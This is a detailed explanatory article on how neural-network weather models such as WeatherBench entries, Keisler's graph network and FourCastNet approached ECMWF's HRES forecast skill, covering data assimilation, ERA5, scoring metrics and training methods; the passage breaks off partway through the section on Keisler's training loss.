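# How machine-learning weather models overtook ECMWF's high-resolution forecast, 2018 to 2023

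## How ECMWF forecasts the weather and how a forecast is scored

Weather services have relied for decades on numerical weather prediction, which forecasts the weather by solving the physical equations of the atmosphere, step by step, on a grid that covers the globe. Neural networks, which are adjustable mathematical functions that a computer fits to examples, learned to forecast from records of past weather instead, without being programmed with those equations. In 2018 their forecasts were less accurate than those of very coarse physical simulations. By 2023 the best networks matched or beat the best single forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) on standard scores. ECMWF is an intergovernmental organisation founded in 1975, and its system is the usual standard of comparison. "Medium range" here means roughly two days to two weeks ahead.

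### From observations to a forecast

Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet (2015), in *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction*, trace the physical method to Cleveland Abbe and Vilhelm Bjerknes, who proposed at the turn of the twentieth century that forecasting is an initial value problem, in which the laws of physics are used to calculate future weather from the present state of the atmosphere. A group in Princeton first tried this on an electronic computer in 1950, using past cases, and the first real-time forecasts followed in Stockholm in 1954.

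The first difficulty in forecasting is establishing the present state of the atmosphere, because nobody can measure all of it at once. Satellites, ground stations, buoys, balloons and aircraft supply millions of readings, but at scattered places and times, and every reading has some error. ECMWF fills the gaps by data assimilation, which combines the observations with a short forecast started from the previous estimate. The result, called the analysis, is the best estimate of the state of the atmosphere at one moment. Isaksen (2013), in *Data assimilation at ECMWF*, reported that twice a day ECMWF used 11 to 13 million observations to correct some 80 million model variables. With so many more variables than observations, the observations alone could not determine the state, so the short forecast has to supply the rest.

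Since 1997 ECMWF has used a form of data assimilation called 4D-Var, which works over a window of time, ECMWF explains, at first 6 hours long and later 12. The computer runs the forecast model through the window, calculates what each instrument should have recorded, and compares that with what it did record. It then adjusts the state at the start of the window to reduce the disagreement, without straying further from the short forecast than the likely errors justify. Apart from some terms for instrument bias, the quantity that Hersbach, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *The ERA5 global reanalysis*, minimise is

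$$J(x)=\tfrac12 (x-x_b)^T B^{-1}(x-x_b)+\tfrac12 (y-H(x))^T R^{-1}(y-H(x))$$

Here $x$ is the state sought, $x_b$ the short forecast, $y$ the observations, and $H$ the calculation that turns a state into simulated observations. The matrices $B$ and $R$ hold the expected errors of the short forecast and of the observations. For example, if the short forecast of a single temperature is 10 °C with a typical error of 1 degree, and a thermometer reads 12 °C with a typical error of 2 degrees, $J$ is smallest at 10.4 °C. This is closer to the forecast because the forecast's smaller error gives it four times the weight of the thermometer reading.

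ECMWF's model starts from the analysis and steps forward in time. The model and its data assimilation are together called the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS). The model solves equations for the motion of air on a rotating Earth, the conservation of mass and energy, and the gas law that relates pressure, density and temperature. In 2015 it did this at about half a billion points per time step, according to Bauer and colleagues. For processes too small for the grid, such as turbulence near the ground or air currents inside a thundercloud, the model uses parameterisations, which are formulas for their average effect on a grid cell. ECMWF's *Machine learning for numerical weather prediction* gives a time step of 9 minutes, so a ten-day forecast takes 1,600 steps.

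The output is a series of maps of temperature, wind, humidity and other variables. Each map has a lead time, which is the time between the start of the forecast and the moment the map describes. A short stretch of the forecast also becomes the $x_b$ of the next data assimilation.

The neural networks had to beat HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution forecast. From 2018 to 2023, HRES had a grid spacing of about 9 km and 137 vertical levels, and it produced ten-day forecasts twice a day. In *WeatherBench*, a benchmark for machine-learning forecasts, Rasp, Dueben and colleagues (2020) estimated that one such run took about an hour on a cluster with 11,664 processor cores.

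### Why one forecast is not enough

In 1963 Edward Lorenz showed that the atmosphere is chaotic, so even very small errors in the starting state eventually prevent detailed prediction (ECMWF, *30 Years of Ensemble Forecasting and Symposium for Prof. Tim Palmer*, 2022). Bauer and colleagues give the example of a six-day forecast for 15 February 2014 that went badly wrong over Europe. They traced the error back along the path of an atmospheric wave to the tropical East Pacific, where wind observations were scarce. When they reran the forecast and held that region close to the analysis, the error over Europe fell by about half.

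To estimate how uncertain a forecast is, forecasters run the model many times from slightly different starting states. This set of runs is called an ensemble, and each run is a member. Forecasters can be more confident when the members agree, and the share of members that predict rain at a place gives a probability of rain there. *Twenty-five years of ensemble prediction at ECMWF* reports that ECMWF completed its first operational ensemble run on 24 November 1992, with 33 members on a grid of about 200 km. By 2020, according to *Monitoring the ECMWF forecast system* (Lavers, 2020), the ensemble had 50 perturbed members and one unperturbed control run, all on an 18 km grid, twice as coarse as that of HRES. ECMWF did not move the ensemble to a 9 km grid until June 2023.

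HRES was the most accurate single run on average because of its finer grid. On any given day some ensemble member might do better, but ECMWF warned users that nobody can pick that member in advance. The ensemble mean, which is the average of all the members, usually has smaller errors than HRES at longer lead times, but it is smoother than any real weather map because averaging removes the features on which the members disagree. HRES was the natural comparison for the early machine-learning models because they also produced one forecast at a time.

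### ERA5, the training record

A network that learns from past weather needs a long record of it. ECMWF's archive of daily analyses is a poor choice because ECMWF upgrades the IFS every year or so, and each upgrade changes the character of the analyses. A network trained on them could learn the effects of software changes as if they were changes in the weather. A reanalysis avoids this problem by reconstructing past weather from the old observations with one fixed system.

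ERA5 is ECMWF's fifth atmospheric reanalysis. Hersbach and colleagues built it with the version of the IFS in operation from March to November 2016, on a 31 km grid with 137 levels, using 4D-Var with 12-hour windows. It provides a complete state of the atmosphere for every hour. For the public version, they converted the fields to a regular grid of 0.25 degrees in latitude and longitude (about 28 km at the equator), with about a million points on each of 37 constant-pressure levels. From 1979 to 2019 the system took in 94.6 billion observations.

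ERA5 suits machine learning because it has no gaps, uses the same format for every hour, and is free for anyone to download. Forty years of hourly data give about 350,000 samples, but Rasp and colleagues cautioned in 2020 that this overstates the amount of independent data, since the weather changes little from one hour to the next. If a new weather situation arises once a day, there are only about 15,000 independent samples, and they could not tell whether that was enough to train a complex network.

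ERA5 is also less uniform than its fixed software suggests. It used about 0.75 million observations a day in 1979 and 24 million by January 2019, so its later years are much more reliable. Hersbach and colleagues produced the decades in parallel streams and joined them afterwards, which left a jump in upper-air temperatures at the start of 2000. ERA5 now goes back to 1940, but the networks of 2022 and 2023 trained only on data from 1979 onwards. In *The rise of data-driven weather forecasting*, Ben Bouallègue, Clare and colleagues (2023) explain that the earlier decades became available late, and that they are less accurate because there were so few satellite data before 1980. A reanalysis is also partly a model product, and Rasp and colleagues urged caution about its rainfall in particular, which often differs from gauge measurements.

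### Two test fields

Most comparisons between forecasts are based on two quantities high above the ground. Meteorologists label heights in the atmosphere by pressure, which falls from about 1,000 hectopascals (hPa) at sea level to 500 hPa at around 5.5 km.

Z500 is the geopotential at the 500 hPa level, the energy it takes to raise one kilogram from sea level to the height where the pressure is 500 hPa. Dividing it by the acceleration of gravity, 9.81 m/s², gives that height in metres. The 500 hPa surface is lower where the air beneath is cold and dense and higher where it is warm. A map of Z500 therefore shows the large ridges and troughs that steer storms and separate mild spells from cold ones.

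T850 is the temperature at 850 hPa, at an altitude of about 1.5 km. Temperature at that height varies little between afternoon and night, so it changes mainly as warm and cold air masses pass, including those that bring heat waves and cold spells.

Both fields are smooth, and physical models forecast them very well. Good scores on them are weak evidence of how well a model forecasts rain or gusts in a particular town.

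### Two scores

The root mean square error (RMSE) is the typical size of the forecast's errors, with large errors counting more than in proportion. On a latitude-longitude grid the cells shrink towards the poles, so each row of points needs a weight that reflects its true area. For one forecast, Rasp and colleagues compute

$$\text{RMSE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N_{\text{lat}}N_{\text{lon}}}\sum_{j}\sum_{k}L(j)\,(f_{j,k}-t_{j,k})^2},\qquad L(j)=\frac{\cos(\text{lat}_j)}{\frac{1}{N_{\text{lat}}}\sum_{j}\cos(\text{lat}_j)}$$

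and then average over all forecasts. Here $f$ is the forecast and $t$ the truth, usually an analysis or ERA5, at latitude $j$ and longitude $k$. Take a toy grid of two points, one on the equator and one at 60 degrees north. The cosines are 1 and 0.5, their mean is 0.75, and the weights come to 1.33 and 0.67. If the temperature forecast is wrong by 1 K on the equator and by 4 K in the north, the weighted mean of the squares is (1.33 × 1 + 0.67 × 16) / 2 = 6, and the RMSE is 2.4 K. Without weights it would be 2.9 K.

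The anomaly correlation coefficient (ACC) measures whether the forecast puts the unusual weather in the right places. Both forecast and truth first have the climatology, the long-term average for each point, subtracted from them. With primes for the remaining anomalies,

$$\text{ACC}=\frac{\sum L\,f'\,t'}{\sqrt{\sum L\,f'^2\;\sum L\,t'^2}}$$

A value of 1 means that the two patterns agree perfectly, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that the forecast has warm and cold exactly reversed. If three points of equal weight were actually 2 K warmer, 1 K colder and 2 K colder than normal, and the forecast had them 1 K warmer, 2 K colder and 2 K colder, the top of the fraction is 2 + 2 + 4 = 8, the bottom is √(9 × 9) = 9, and the ACC is 0.89. Halving every forecast anomaly leaves the ACC at 0.89 but raises the RMSE from 0.8 to 1.0 K. ACC therefore measures the pattern and not its strength, which is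 one reason to report both scores. By convention, an ACC above 0.6 marks a useful forecast and one above 0.8 a highly accurate one. According to ECMWF's user guide, the ACC of a single run typically drops to 0.6 at day 8 or 9, and that of the ensemble mean at about day 10.

### The standard to beat

A score means little without a baseline to compare it with. The two simplest baselines are persistence, which assumes the weather stays as it was at the start of the forecast, and climatology, which gives the historical average. A method is useful only if it beats both. Rasp and colleagues scored both baselines alongside ECMWF's operational forecast for 2017 and 2018, after putting all fields on a coarse grid of 5.625 degrees.

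| Forecast | Z500 RMSE, m²/s² (day 3 / day 5) | T850 RMSE, K (day 3 / day 5) | Z500 ACC (day 3 / day 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 936 / 1033 | 4.23 / 4.56 | 0.62 / 0.53 |
| Climatology, one average for the whole year | 1075 | 5.51 | 0 |
| Climatology, one average per calendar week | 816 | 3.50 | 0.65 |
| ECMWF operational forecast | 154 / 334 | 1.36 / 2.03 | 0.99 / 0.95 |

In terms of height, ECMWF's typical Z500 error was about 16 metres at day 3 and 34 metres at day 5, against 83 metres for the weekly climatology. Persistence is more accurate than climatology only for the first day or two. Weekly climatology's ACC of 0.65 would count as "useful" by the convention because Rasp and colleagues subtracted a single average for the whole year, so simply forecasting warmth in July and cold in January raised the score. ACC values from different studies are comparable only if the studies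 use the same climatology.

ECMWF's lead over the simple forecasts grew over decades. Bauer and colleagues found that skill at three to ten days ahead had improved by about one day per decade, so a six-day forecast in 2015 was as accurate as a five-day forecast ten years earlier. According to ThatsMaths' *Weather Forecasts get Better and Better* (2020), a one-week forecast had become about as good as a three-day forecast was in 1980. Raw scores are a noisy measure of progress because some years are easier to forecast than others. Hersbach and colleagues avoided this problem by running forecasts for the same past dates with the 2016 system used for ERA5 and the 2006 system used for the previous reanalysis. They found that the newer system gained up to a day of forecast skill.

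The progress came in small steps, from better use of satellites, finer grids, improved parameterisations and faster computers. In ECMWF's evaluation, its major upgrade of June 2023 improved HRES scores for upper-air fields in the lower atmosphere by around 1 to 3 percent in the northern hemisphere and the tropics. HRES was still improving as the neural networks approached its skill. In the northern hemisphere outside the tropics, the lead time at which the HRES Z500 forecast fell below an ACC of 0.8 had just reached a new high.

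### What a machine-learning weather model is

A machine-learning weather model replaces the equations with one fitted function. Let $X_t$ be the global fields of wind, temperature, humidity and geopotential at time $t$. The model is a function $f_\theta$ with many adjustable parameters $\theta$, and its forecast for, say, six hours later is $f_\theta(X_t)$. Training uses pairs of states six hours apart from ERA5. A computer compares the function's output with the state that actually followed and gradually adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the error, usually the squared error. For longer lead times, the trained model runs repeatedly on its own output, a procedure called rollout, and forty passes make a ten-day forecast. The models of 2022 and 2023 typically used about 13 vertical levels, compared with 137 in the IFS. According to ECMWF, they produce a ten-day forecast in a couple of minutes on a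 single graphics processor, while the IFS takes about half an hour on some 50 supercomputer nodes. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues describe physical forecasting as deduction from laws and learned forecasting as induction from cases, which raises the question of how a learned model will handle extremes absent from its training data. A learned model still needs data assimilation to supply the analysis it starts from, and the states it trained on were produced by the IFS.

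## The first neural networks and the WeatherBench benchmark, 2018 to 2021

One of the first attempts to forecast the real global atmosphere with a neural network came from ECMWF. In *Challenges and design choices for global weather and climate models*, Dueben and Bauer (2018) built what they called a toy model to expose the difficulties of the approach, not to rival the IFS. It forecast only Z500, on a 6 degree grid with 1,860 points. They trained it on 67,200 hourly maps from ERA5, covering January 2010 to August 2017. The network calculated from each map how much Z500 would change over the next hour. A standard time-stepping formula combined that change with the previous two to produce the next map, and 120 steps made a five-day forecast.

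They tried two designs. The global network took in the whole map and predicted the changes at all points at once. The local network took in a square of at most 9 by 9 points and predicted the change at its centre, so they could apply it at one point after another across the globe. The local design was much more accurate. Because the same network was used at every location, each map supplied well over a thousand training examples instead of one, and these covered many kinds of weather.

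In ten test forecasts, the local network beat persistence throughout the five days, while the global network barely improved on it. Early in the forecast, the local network also beat a run of the IFS on a very coarse grid. Rasp and colleagues later described the local network as unable to beat that baseline, which understates its early performance. However, its early lead was partly due to converting the IFS run to the test grid, which gave that run an error before the forecast began.

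Dueben and Bauer had to hold the grid rows nearest the poles fixed to suppress chequerboard patterns that grew there. No version of the network remained stable for more than two weeks. Adding temperature near the ground as a second field did not improve the Z500 forecast, and time steps longer than an hour made it much worse. Dueben and Bauer expected that it would be hard for networks of this type to compete with physical models in the medium range.

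### Practising on simulated atmospheres

Less than eight years of data is a small training set, but a climate model can simulate as much weather as a researcher wants. In 2018 Sebastian Scher trained a network on 100 years of simulated weather from a very simple climate model with no seasons, mountains or moisture. The network forecast that model's weather well, and when repeatedly fed its own output it produced a stable and fairly realistic climate. Scher and Messori (2019), in *Weather and climate forecasting with neural networks*, applied the same design to more realistic simulations, with 800 years of daily data from each.

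These networks were convolutional, a type developed for images. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the map. At each position it multiplies the values underneath by the weights and adds up the products. The filter is the same everywhere, so the layer shares the advantage of Dueben and Bauer's local network. Using several layers in sequence lets information from further away reach each point. A typical layer has dozens of filters, each responding to a different pattern.

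The networks beat persistence at most lead times, but their errors grew as the simulations became more complex. More training data helped up to about 100 years and made little difference after that. The thesis *Artificial intelligence in weather and climate prediction* gives 50 to 100 years as sufficient for the same kind of task. ERA5 offered about 40 years at the time, which suggested that real weather records were shorter than ideal, but not hopelessly short. With seasons included, the network's long simulations went wrong and skipped summer in some years.

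For one of the simulations, doubling the training data from 100 to 200 years made the one-day forecasts more accurate but the six-day forecasts, which consisted of six one-day steps, less accurate. Scher and Messori suggested that the first-day errors, though smaller, may have been of a kind that grows faster.

They also trained networks on the ERA5 data that Dueben and Bauer had used, and reached nearly the opposite conclusion about time steps. Their one-hour network was unstable, while a network with a 24-hour step was about as accurate as Dueben and Bauer's. Their explanation was that a stack of convolutional layers can combine several short steps into a single pass. They generally got the best forecast for a given lead time by training a network for exactly that lead time.

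### Three ways to reach day 5

Rasp and Thuerey (2020), in *Data-driven medium-range weather prediction with a Resnet pretrained on climate simulations*, distinguish three methods of making a learned forecast. Write $X_0$ for the starting state. A five-day forecast is then one of

$$f^{(5\,\text{days})}(X_0),\qquad f(X_0,\;5\text{ days}),\qquad \underbrace{f(f(\cdots f}_{20\text{ passes}}(X_0)\cdots))$$

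Direct forecasting, on the left, uses a separate network for each lead time. Each network can specialise, but nothing ensures that the map for day 4 leads plausibly to the map for day 5. Continuous forecasting, in the middle, uses a single network that takes the lead time as an extra input and can forecast any moment within the range it trained on. Iterative forecasting, or rollout, on the right, feeds a single network's output back in as its next input, here in steps of six hours. It can run for any number of steps, but the network must output every field it needs as input, whereas a direct network can take in a hundred maps and output one.

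Rollout also lets errors build up. Suppose that each pass adds one unit of new error and multiplies the existing error by 1.1. After 20 passes the total is 57 units, and with a multiplier of 1.2 it is 187. Chaos makes a physical model's errors grow too, but *Can Machines Learn to Predict Weather?* (Weyn, Durran and Caruana, 2019) describes an additional weakness of neural networks. In training, every input is a realistic state of the atmosphere, but in a rollout the inputs are the network's own slightly wrong outputs, which after several passes can look unlike anything in the training data. The network then responds arbitrarily, which pushes its next output further from reality. It contains no physical laws to correct this drift, and training on single steps does not penalise it, because the error after one step can be tiny.

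### Rollouts that stayed stable

Weyn and Durran, atmospheric scientists at the University of Washington, and Caruana, of Microsoft Research, nevertheless chose rollout. Their 2019 networks covered the northern hemisphere on a 2.5 degree grid and were trained on 24 years of data from a US reanalysis. All of them forecast Z500, and some also forecast the thickness of the layer of air between 700 and 300 hPa, which indicates how warm that layer is. In each pass, a network took in two maps six hours apart and produced the next two.

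For comparison, Weyn and colleagues ran the type of physical model that produced the first computer forecasts in 1950. It needs nothing but the Z500 field and solves one equation,

$$\frac{D}{Dt}\left(\zeta+2\Omega\sin\phi\right)=0$$

where $\zeta$ is the spin of the air relative to the ground, $\Omega$ the Earth's rate of rotation and $\phi$ the latitude. The equation states that a parcel of air keeps its total spin as it moves. Such a model can carry storms along, but it cannot capture large changes in their strength. The networks had much smaller errors over three days, and even those with only Z500 as input forecast the strengthening and weakening of weather systems. In April 2007, for example, two troughs over the United States deepened sharply within a day before a late snowstorm. The 1950s-style model missed this and the networks captured it reasonably well. So the Z500 maps held information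 about storm growth that the old equation could not use. A modern US operational model was still far more accurate than any of the networks.

The best network of 2019 beat climatology for about five days. In *Improving data-driven global weather prediction using deep convolutional neural networks*, Weyn, Durran and Caruana (2020) extended the forecast to the whole globe with a successor network. A filter that slides over a latitude-longitude map covers a wide area at the equator but a much smaller one near the poles, so they projected the globe onto the six faces of a cube, with 48 by 48 points on each face, or about 1.9 degrees between points. At the edge of a face, the filter takes values from the neighbouring face. The four faces around the equator share one set of filters, and the two polar faces share another. Because storms rotate in opposite directions in the two hemispheres, the program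 flips the Arctic face before each convolution and flips it back afterwards.

The network was a U-Net, a convolutional design that shrinks the map in stages, so that small filters cover large weather systems, and then enlarges it again. Links between the shrinking and enlarging halves preserve fine detail. The U-Net had about 700,000 adjustable parameters, whereas a network that connected every input value to every output value would have needed 18 billion. The U-Net forecast four fields: the heights of the 500 and 1,000 hPa surfaces, the thickness, and the temperature two metres above the ground. It also took incoming sunlight, terrain height and a map of land and sea as inputs.

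To keep rollouts on course, Weyn and colleagues changed what the training minimised. If $X_t$ stands for the pair of maps ending at hour $t$, the quantity was in essence

$$J=\lVert f_\theta(X_t)-X_{t+12}\rVert^2+\lVert f_\theta(f_\theta(X_t))-X_{t+24}\rVert^2$$

The second term measures the error in a forecast that starts from the network's own output, so training now penalises errors that grow in the next pass. More passes would cover more of the rollout, but the researchers stopped at two because the computation rises in proportion and long training rollouts seemed to make the forecasts too smooth in their tests.

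All the four-week test forecasts remained stable. So did year-long simulations, which followed the seasons roughly correctly with changing sunlight as the only seasonal input. The two-pass training may not fully explain this stability, since the best network of 2019 had produced plausible states for two weeks without it. The maps were too smooth at long range, and the network tended to underestimate the persistent high-pressure ridges that bring heat waves and drought.

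The network was more accurate than a coarse version of the IFS with a grid of about 2.8 degrees, but less accurate than one with a grid of about 1.9 degrees. It was two to three days behind ECMWF's operational model for long-range forecasts, which used a 16 km grid. The network's Z500 ACC fell to 0.5 just before day 7, while ECMWF's did so after nine and a half days. But the network took less than 0.2 seconds to produce a four-week forecast on one graphics processor, so 1,000 forecasts would take about three minutes. The 1.9 degree IFS would have needed about 16 days to run as many on a 36-core computer.

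### WeatherBench

By early 2020 nobody could rank these networks, because the studies used different grids, test years and scores. One had used simulated weather, and another had covered only one hemisphere. Rasp and colleagues, including Dueben, Scher and Weyn, created WeatherBench in response. They pointed to image recognition, where shared test sets had let researchers compare methods directly and had drawn newcomers into the field.

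WeatherBench contains hourly ERA5 fields for 1979 to 2018, interpolated to three coarser grids of 5.625, 2.8125 and about 1.4 degrees. The coarsest grid has 32 by 64 points, spaced about 600 km apart at the equator. The data include wind, temperature, humidity and geopotential on 13 pressure levels, along with surface fields such as temperature and rainfall. They take up 191 gigabytes on the coarsest grid, while a single level of one variable takes up almost 700 gigabytes at ERA5's original resolution.

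WeatherBench reserved 2017 and 2018 for the final test. Researchers could train on anything up to the end of 2016, and Rasp and colleagues advised them to set aside an unbroken part of that period for choosing between designs. Random days would not work, because a network could score well on them by having trained on the neighbouring days. The main score was the RMSE of Z500 and T850 at three and five days, with every forecast converted to the 5.625 degree grid. Scores on the finer grids differed by less than 1 percent.

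The WeatherBench team trained two simple models as baselines. One was a linear regression, which predicts each value as a weighted sum of the values on the starting map. The other was a five-layer convolutional network with about 314,000 parameters, which used only Z500 and T850. The team also included the IFS at two coarse resolutions, T42 (about 2.8 degrees) and T63 (about 1.9 degrees). The number after the T is how many of the model's shortest waves fit around the globe. The table also includes the 2020 network of Weyn and colleagues, with the scores Rasp and Thuerey report for it.

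| Forecast | Z500 RMSE at day 3, m²/s² | Z500 RMSE at day 5, m²/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly climatology | 816 | 816 |
| Linear regression, direct | 693 | 783 |
| Linear regression, rollout | 718 | 810 |
| Convolutional network, direct | 626 | 757 |
| Convolutional network, rollout | 1114 | 1559 |
| Weyn and colleagues, 2020, rollout | 373 | 611 |
| IFS at T42 | 489 | 743 |
| IFS at T63 | 268 | 463 |
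| Operational IFS | 154 | 334 |

The simple convolutional network, rolled out in six-hour steps, worked well for about a day and a half, and then its errors grew rapidly. By day 5 its forecast was much worse than persistence, which scored 1033. The same type of network did far better when trained directly for day 5, but only just beat the weekly average. Linear regression lost almost no accuracy in rollout, which Rasp and colleagues attributed to its linearity.

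The network of Weyn and colleagues also used six-hour steps, so rollout itself was not the obstacle. Their network had more input fields, a finer grid, a better treatment of the poles, a more elaborate design and two-pass training, so it is impossible to tell from the two scores which change mattered most.

### A deeper network and 150 years of simulated weather

Rasp and Thuerey set the next record on WeatherBench later in 2020, with direct and continuous forecasts. They used a residual network, or Resnet, in which each block of layers computes a correction $F(x)$ and adds it to the block's input:

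$$x_{\text{out}}=x_{\text{in}}+F(x_{\text{in}})$$

Adding each block's input back to its output makes very deep networks easier to train. The network had 19 such blocks, each with two convolutional layers. It worked on the coarsest WeatherBench grid but took in far more information than the earlier networks. Its inputs were wind, temperature, humidity and geopotential on seven levels, plus temperature near the ground, rainfall and sunlight, each at the current time and 6 and 12 hours earlier. The continuous version also took in a map filled with the desired lead time, which was set to a random value between 6 and 120 hours for each training example.

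A network this large tended to overfit, fitting the peculiarities of the training years and doing less well on new ones. The problem was worse at longer lead times, because similar starting states can lead to very different weather five days later, and a network needs many examples to estimate the average outcome. Rasp and Thuerey therefore trained first on 150 years of data from a climate model, then continued on ERA5 with adjustments a hundred times smaller, to refine what the network had already learned. They also trained networks on each source alone. The table gives the Z500 RMSE at day 3 and day 5.

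| Training data | Direct | Continuous |
|---|---|---|
| ERA5 only | 314 / 561 | 331 / 545 |
| Climate simulation only | 323 / 561 | 330 / 548 |
| Climate simulation, then ERA5 | 268 / 523 | 284 / 499 |

Perhaps the most surprising result is in the middle row, where networks trained only on climate simulations predicted the real weather of 2017 and 2018 almost as well as networks trained on ERA5. The climate model evidently reproduces the large-scale movement of air well enough for a network to learn it. Using both sources cut the day-3 error of the direct network by 15 percent. Pretraining did not help with rainfall, which climate models simulate less realistically.

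The direct network was more accurate at day 3 and the continuous one at day 5. Rasp and Thuerey suspected overfitting here too, because forecasting many lead times may act like extra training data and keep the network from memorising particular outcomes. The continuous network's errors grew quickly beyond the five days it had trained on. When Rasp and Thuerey tried rollout with the same design, each pass amplified the errors from the one before. Training over several passes, as Weyn and colleagues had done, would have taken too much computation for such a large network.

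They also examined which changes to the starting map would most affect a three-day forecast of temperature over London. On average, the sensitive region lay to the west, where London's weather usually comes from. In one example, however, it stretched across North America as far as Hawaii, even though physical studies have found that a disturbance takes five to six days just to cross the Atlantic. The network had apparently learned coincidences in the training data along with real connections.

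### How far behind HRES

At day 3 the direct network and the T63 version of the IFS both scored 268. Rasp and Thuerey warned against reading much into this. ECMWF tunes the IFS for its operational resolution, and nobody had tuned it for T63, so some tuning would almost certainly have improved the coarse run. The T63 run also started from ECMWF's operational analysis, while the test used ERA5 as the truth, and converting its fields at such a low resolution added a further error. The mismatch in analyses and the conversion error matter mostly in the first two days. The network had disadvantages too. Its grid was about three times coarser than T63's, and Rasp and Thuerey had not tried all the possible designs.

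HRES, the operational IFS in the first table, was well ahead of both. The best network's Z500 error was 74 percent larger than that of HRES at day 3 and 49 percent larger at day 5. At day 3, the network's error was equivalent to about 27 metres in height, against 16 for HRES. If the HRES error grew linearly between day 3 and day 5, it reached the network's day 3 level after about 4.3 days, so the network was more than a day behind. Physical forecasts had taken roughly a decade to improve by one day of lead time. The 2020 network of Weyn and colleagues had a larger error at day 3 than HRES had at day 5.

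The network's error for temperature near the ground was closer to that of HRES, at 1.42 K against 1.35 K on day 3, but the comparison favored the network. A learned model corrects systematic errors during training, while the HRES forecasts had not received the statistical correction that weather services commonly apply. Averaging over boxes 600 km wide also removes the local detail that a 9 km model is built to provide. The network's maps became smoother with lead time, and by day 5 its rainfall forecast contained no extreme events.

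Neural networks came closest to matching ECMWF in these years at much longer range. In *Sub-seasonal forecasting with a large ensemble of deep-learning weather prediction models* (2021), an ensemble of fast networks was only modestly worse than ECMWF's ensemble over land at four to six weeks ahead, where all systems have little skill. ECMWF's ensemble was better at shorter lead times. Rasp and Thuerey thought a purely learned model was unlikely to close the gap at medium range, because there was too little historical weather data to train one.

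## Keisler's graph network and FourCastNet, early 2022

Two models released within days of each other in February 2022 weakened the argument that forty years of weather data was too little to train on. Keisler (2022), in *Forecasting Global Weather with Graph Neural Networks*, and Pathak, Subramanian and colleagues (2022), in *FourCastNet*, trained their models on ERA5 without pretraining on climate simulations, and both reported scores close to ECMWF's. Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues (2023), in *WeatherBench 2*, the successor to the 2020 benchmark, write that the field began to advance faster in these weeks.

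Both models forecast by rollout in six-hour steps, and both pass far more data from one step to the next than the four fields used by Weyn and colleagues. Keisler added vertical levels, while Pathak and colleagues used few levels but kept ERA5's full horizontal resolution.

| | Keisler | FourCastNet |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 1 degree, 181 × 360 points | 0.25 degree, 720 × 1440 points |
| Fields | 78 (six variables on 13 levels) | 20 (near the ground, on four pressure levels, and total water vapour) |
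| Numbers in one state | about 5 million | about 21 million |
| How information spreads | messages between neighbours on a mesh | Fourier transform of the whole map |
| Longest rollout in training | 12 steps, or 3 days | 2 steps, or 12 hours |
| Test year against physical forecasts | 2020 | 2018 |

### Keisler's denser atmosphere

Keisler's six variables are temperature, the height of the pressure surface, humidity, and the wind in three directions, including vertical. The argument for modelling so many fields was that a network interpolates between patterns in its training data, and when the map is coarse and most variables are missing, the same visible pattern can develop in many ways. With a dense grid and short time steps, the next state depends on simpler, more local causes. Keisler argued that, in the limit, the network would only have to learn the laws of physics.

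Experiments only partly supported this argument. A six-hour step gave better forecasts over several days than a 12-hour step, as expected, but it also beat a three-hour step, presumably because the three-hour step needs twice as many passes, which gives errors more chances to build up. Training first on 2 degree data and then on 1 degree data worked better than training on 1 degree data throughout, and Keisler could not explain why.

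### Message passing

Keisler's network works on a graph, which is a set of nodes joined by edges. Each node $i$ holds a list of numbers $h_i$ describing the atmosphere around it, and each edge from node $j$ to node $i$ holds a list $e_{ij}$, which at the start gives their relative position. In a typical form, one round of message passing is

$$e_{ij}\leftarrow\phi_e(e_{ij},h_i,h_j),\qquad h_i\leftarrow h_i+\phi_h\Big(h_i,\sum_j e_{ij}\Big)$$

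A small neural network $\phi_e$ computes a message for each edge from the numbers at its two ends. Each node then adds up its incoming messages, and a second small network $\phi_h$ turns the sum into a correction to the node's own numbers.

In a toy example, three nodes in a row have temperatures of 10, 14 and 12 degrees. Each message is the neighbour's temperature minus the node's own, and each node's correction is a quarter of the sum of the messages it receives. The middle node receives −4 and −2 and cools to 12.5 degrees, while the outer nodes warm to 11 and 12.5. This rule imitates the spread of heat. After one round, only the middle node has influenced the left node, and the right node's influence reaches the left node in the second round. In a trained network the rules are far more complicated, and the computer finds them by fitting the data.

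All nodes use the same two small networks, so every location supplies training examples, as it does for a convolutional filter. A convolutional filter needs neighbours at fixed positions in a square, but a message-passing network takes their positions as an input, so its nodes can sit anywhere. This suits a sphere, because points on a regular latitude-longitude grid are unevenly spaced. On a 1 degree grid, neighbouring points at the same latitude are 111 km apart at the equator and only 2 km apart one degree from the pole.

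The forecast has three stages:

1. **Encoder.** Points on the latitude-longitude grid send messages to nearby nodes of a mesh derived from an icosahedron, a solid with 20 triangular faces. The mesh has 5,882 nodes, spread almost evenly about 330 km apart. The grid points pass on the 78 fields along with sunlight, terrain height, a land-sea map, the date and their location. Each mesh node ends up with 256 numbers.
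2. **Processor.** The mesh nodes exchange messages with their immediate neighbours for nine rounds.
3. **Decoder.** The mesh nodes send messages back to the latitude-longitude grid. The decoder combines them with the original 78 fields and calculates how much each field will change in six hours. Adding the change to the starting state gives the forecast.

Nine rounds of message passing carry information about 3,000 km across the mesh. Over six hours, that is 500 km/h, faster than jet stream winds. The mesh is much coarser than the grid, but fine detail survives because the decoder also receives the original fields and only has to predict the change.

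The network has 6.7 million parameters, and a five-day forecast takes 0.8 seconds on one graphics processor. Keisler found no overfitting, as the errors on years kept out of training were indistinguishable from those on the training years. Rasp and Thuerey had struggled with overfitting in a network of similar size, especially at longer lead times, so Keisler's six-hour step probably helped.

### Longer rollouts in training, and rescaled errors

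Weyn and colleagues had trained on two passes, covering 24 hours. Keisler went further, in three stages that used rollouts of 4, 8 and 12 steps, or one, two and three days. Leaving out a factor for air density that made little difference, the training minimised

$$J=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{v,\ell,i}a_i\left(\frac{\hat x^{(k)}_{v,\ell,i}-x^{(k)}_{v,\ell,i}}{\sigma_v}\right)^2,\qquad K=4,\;8,\;12$$

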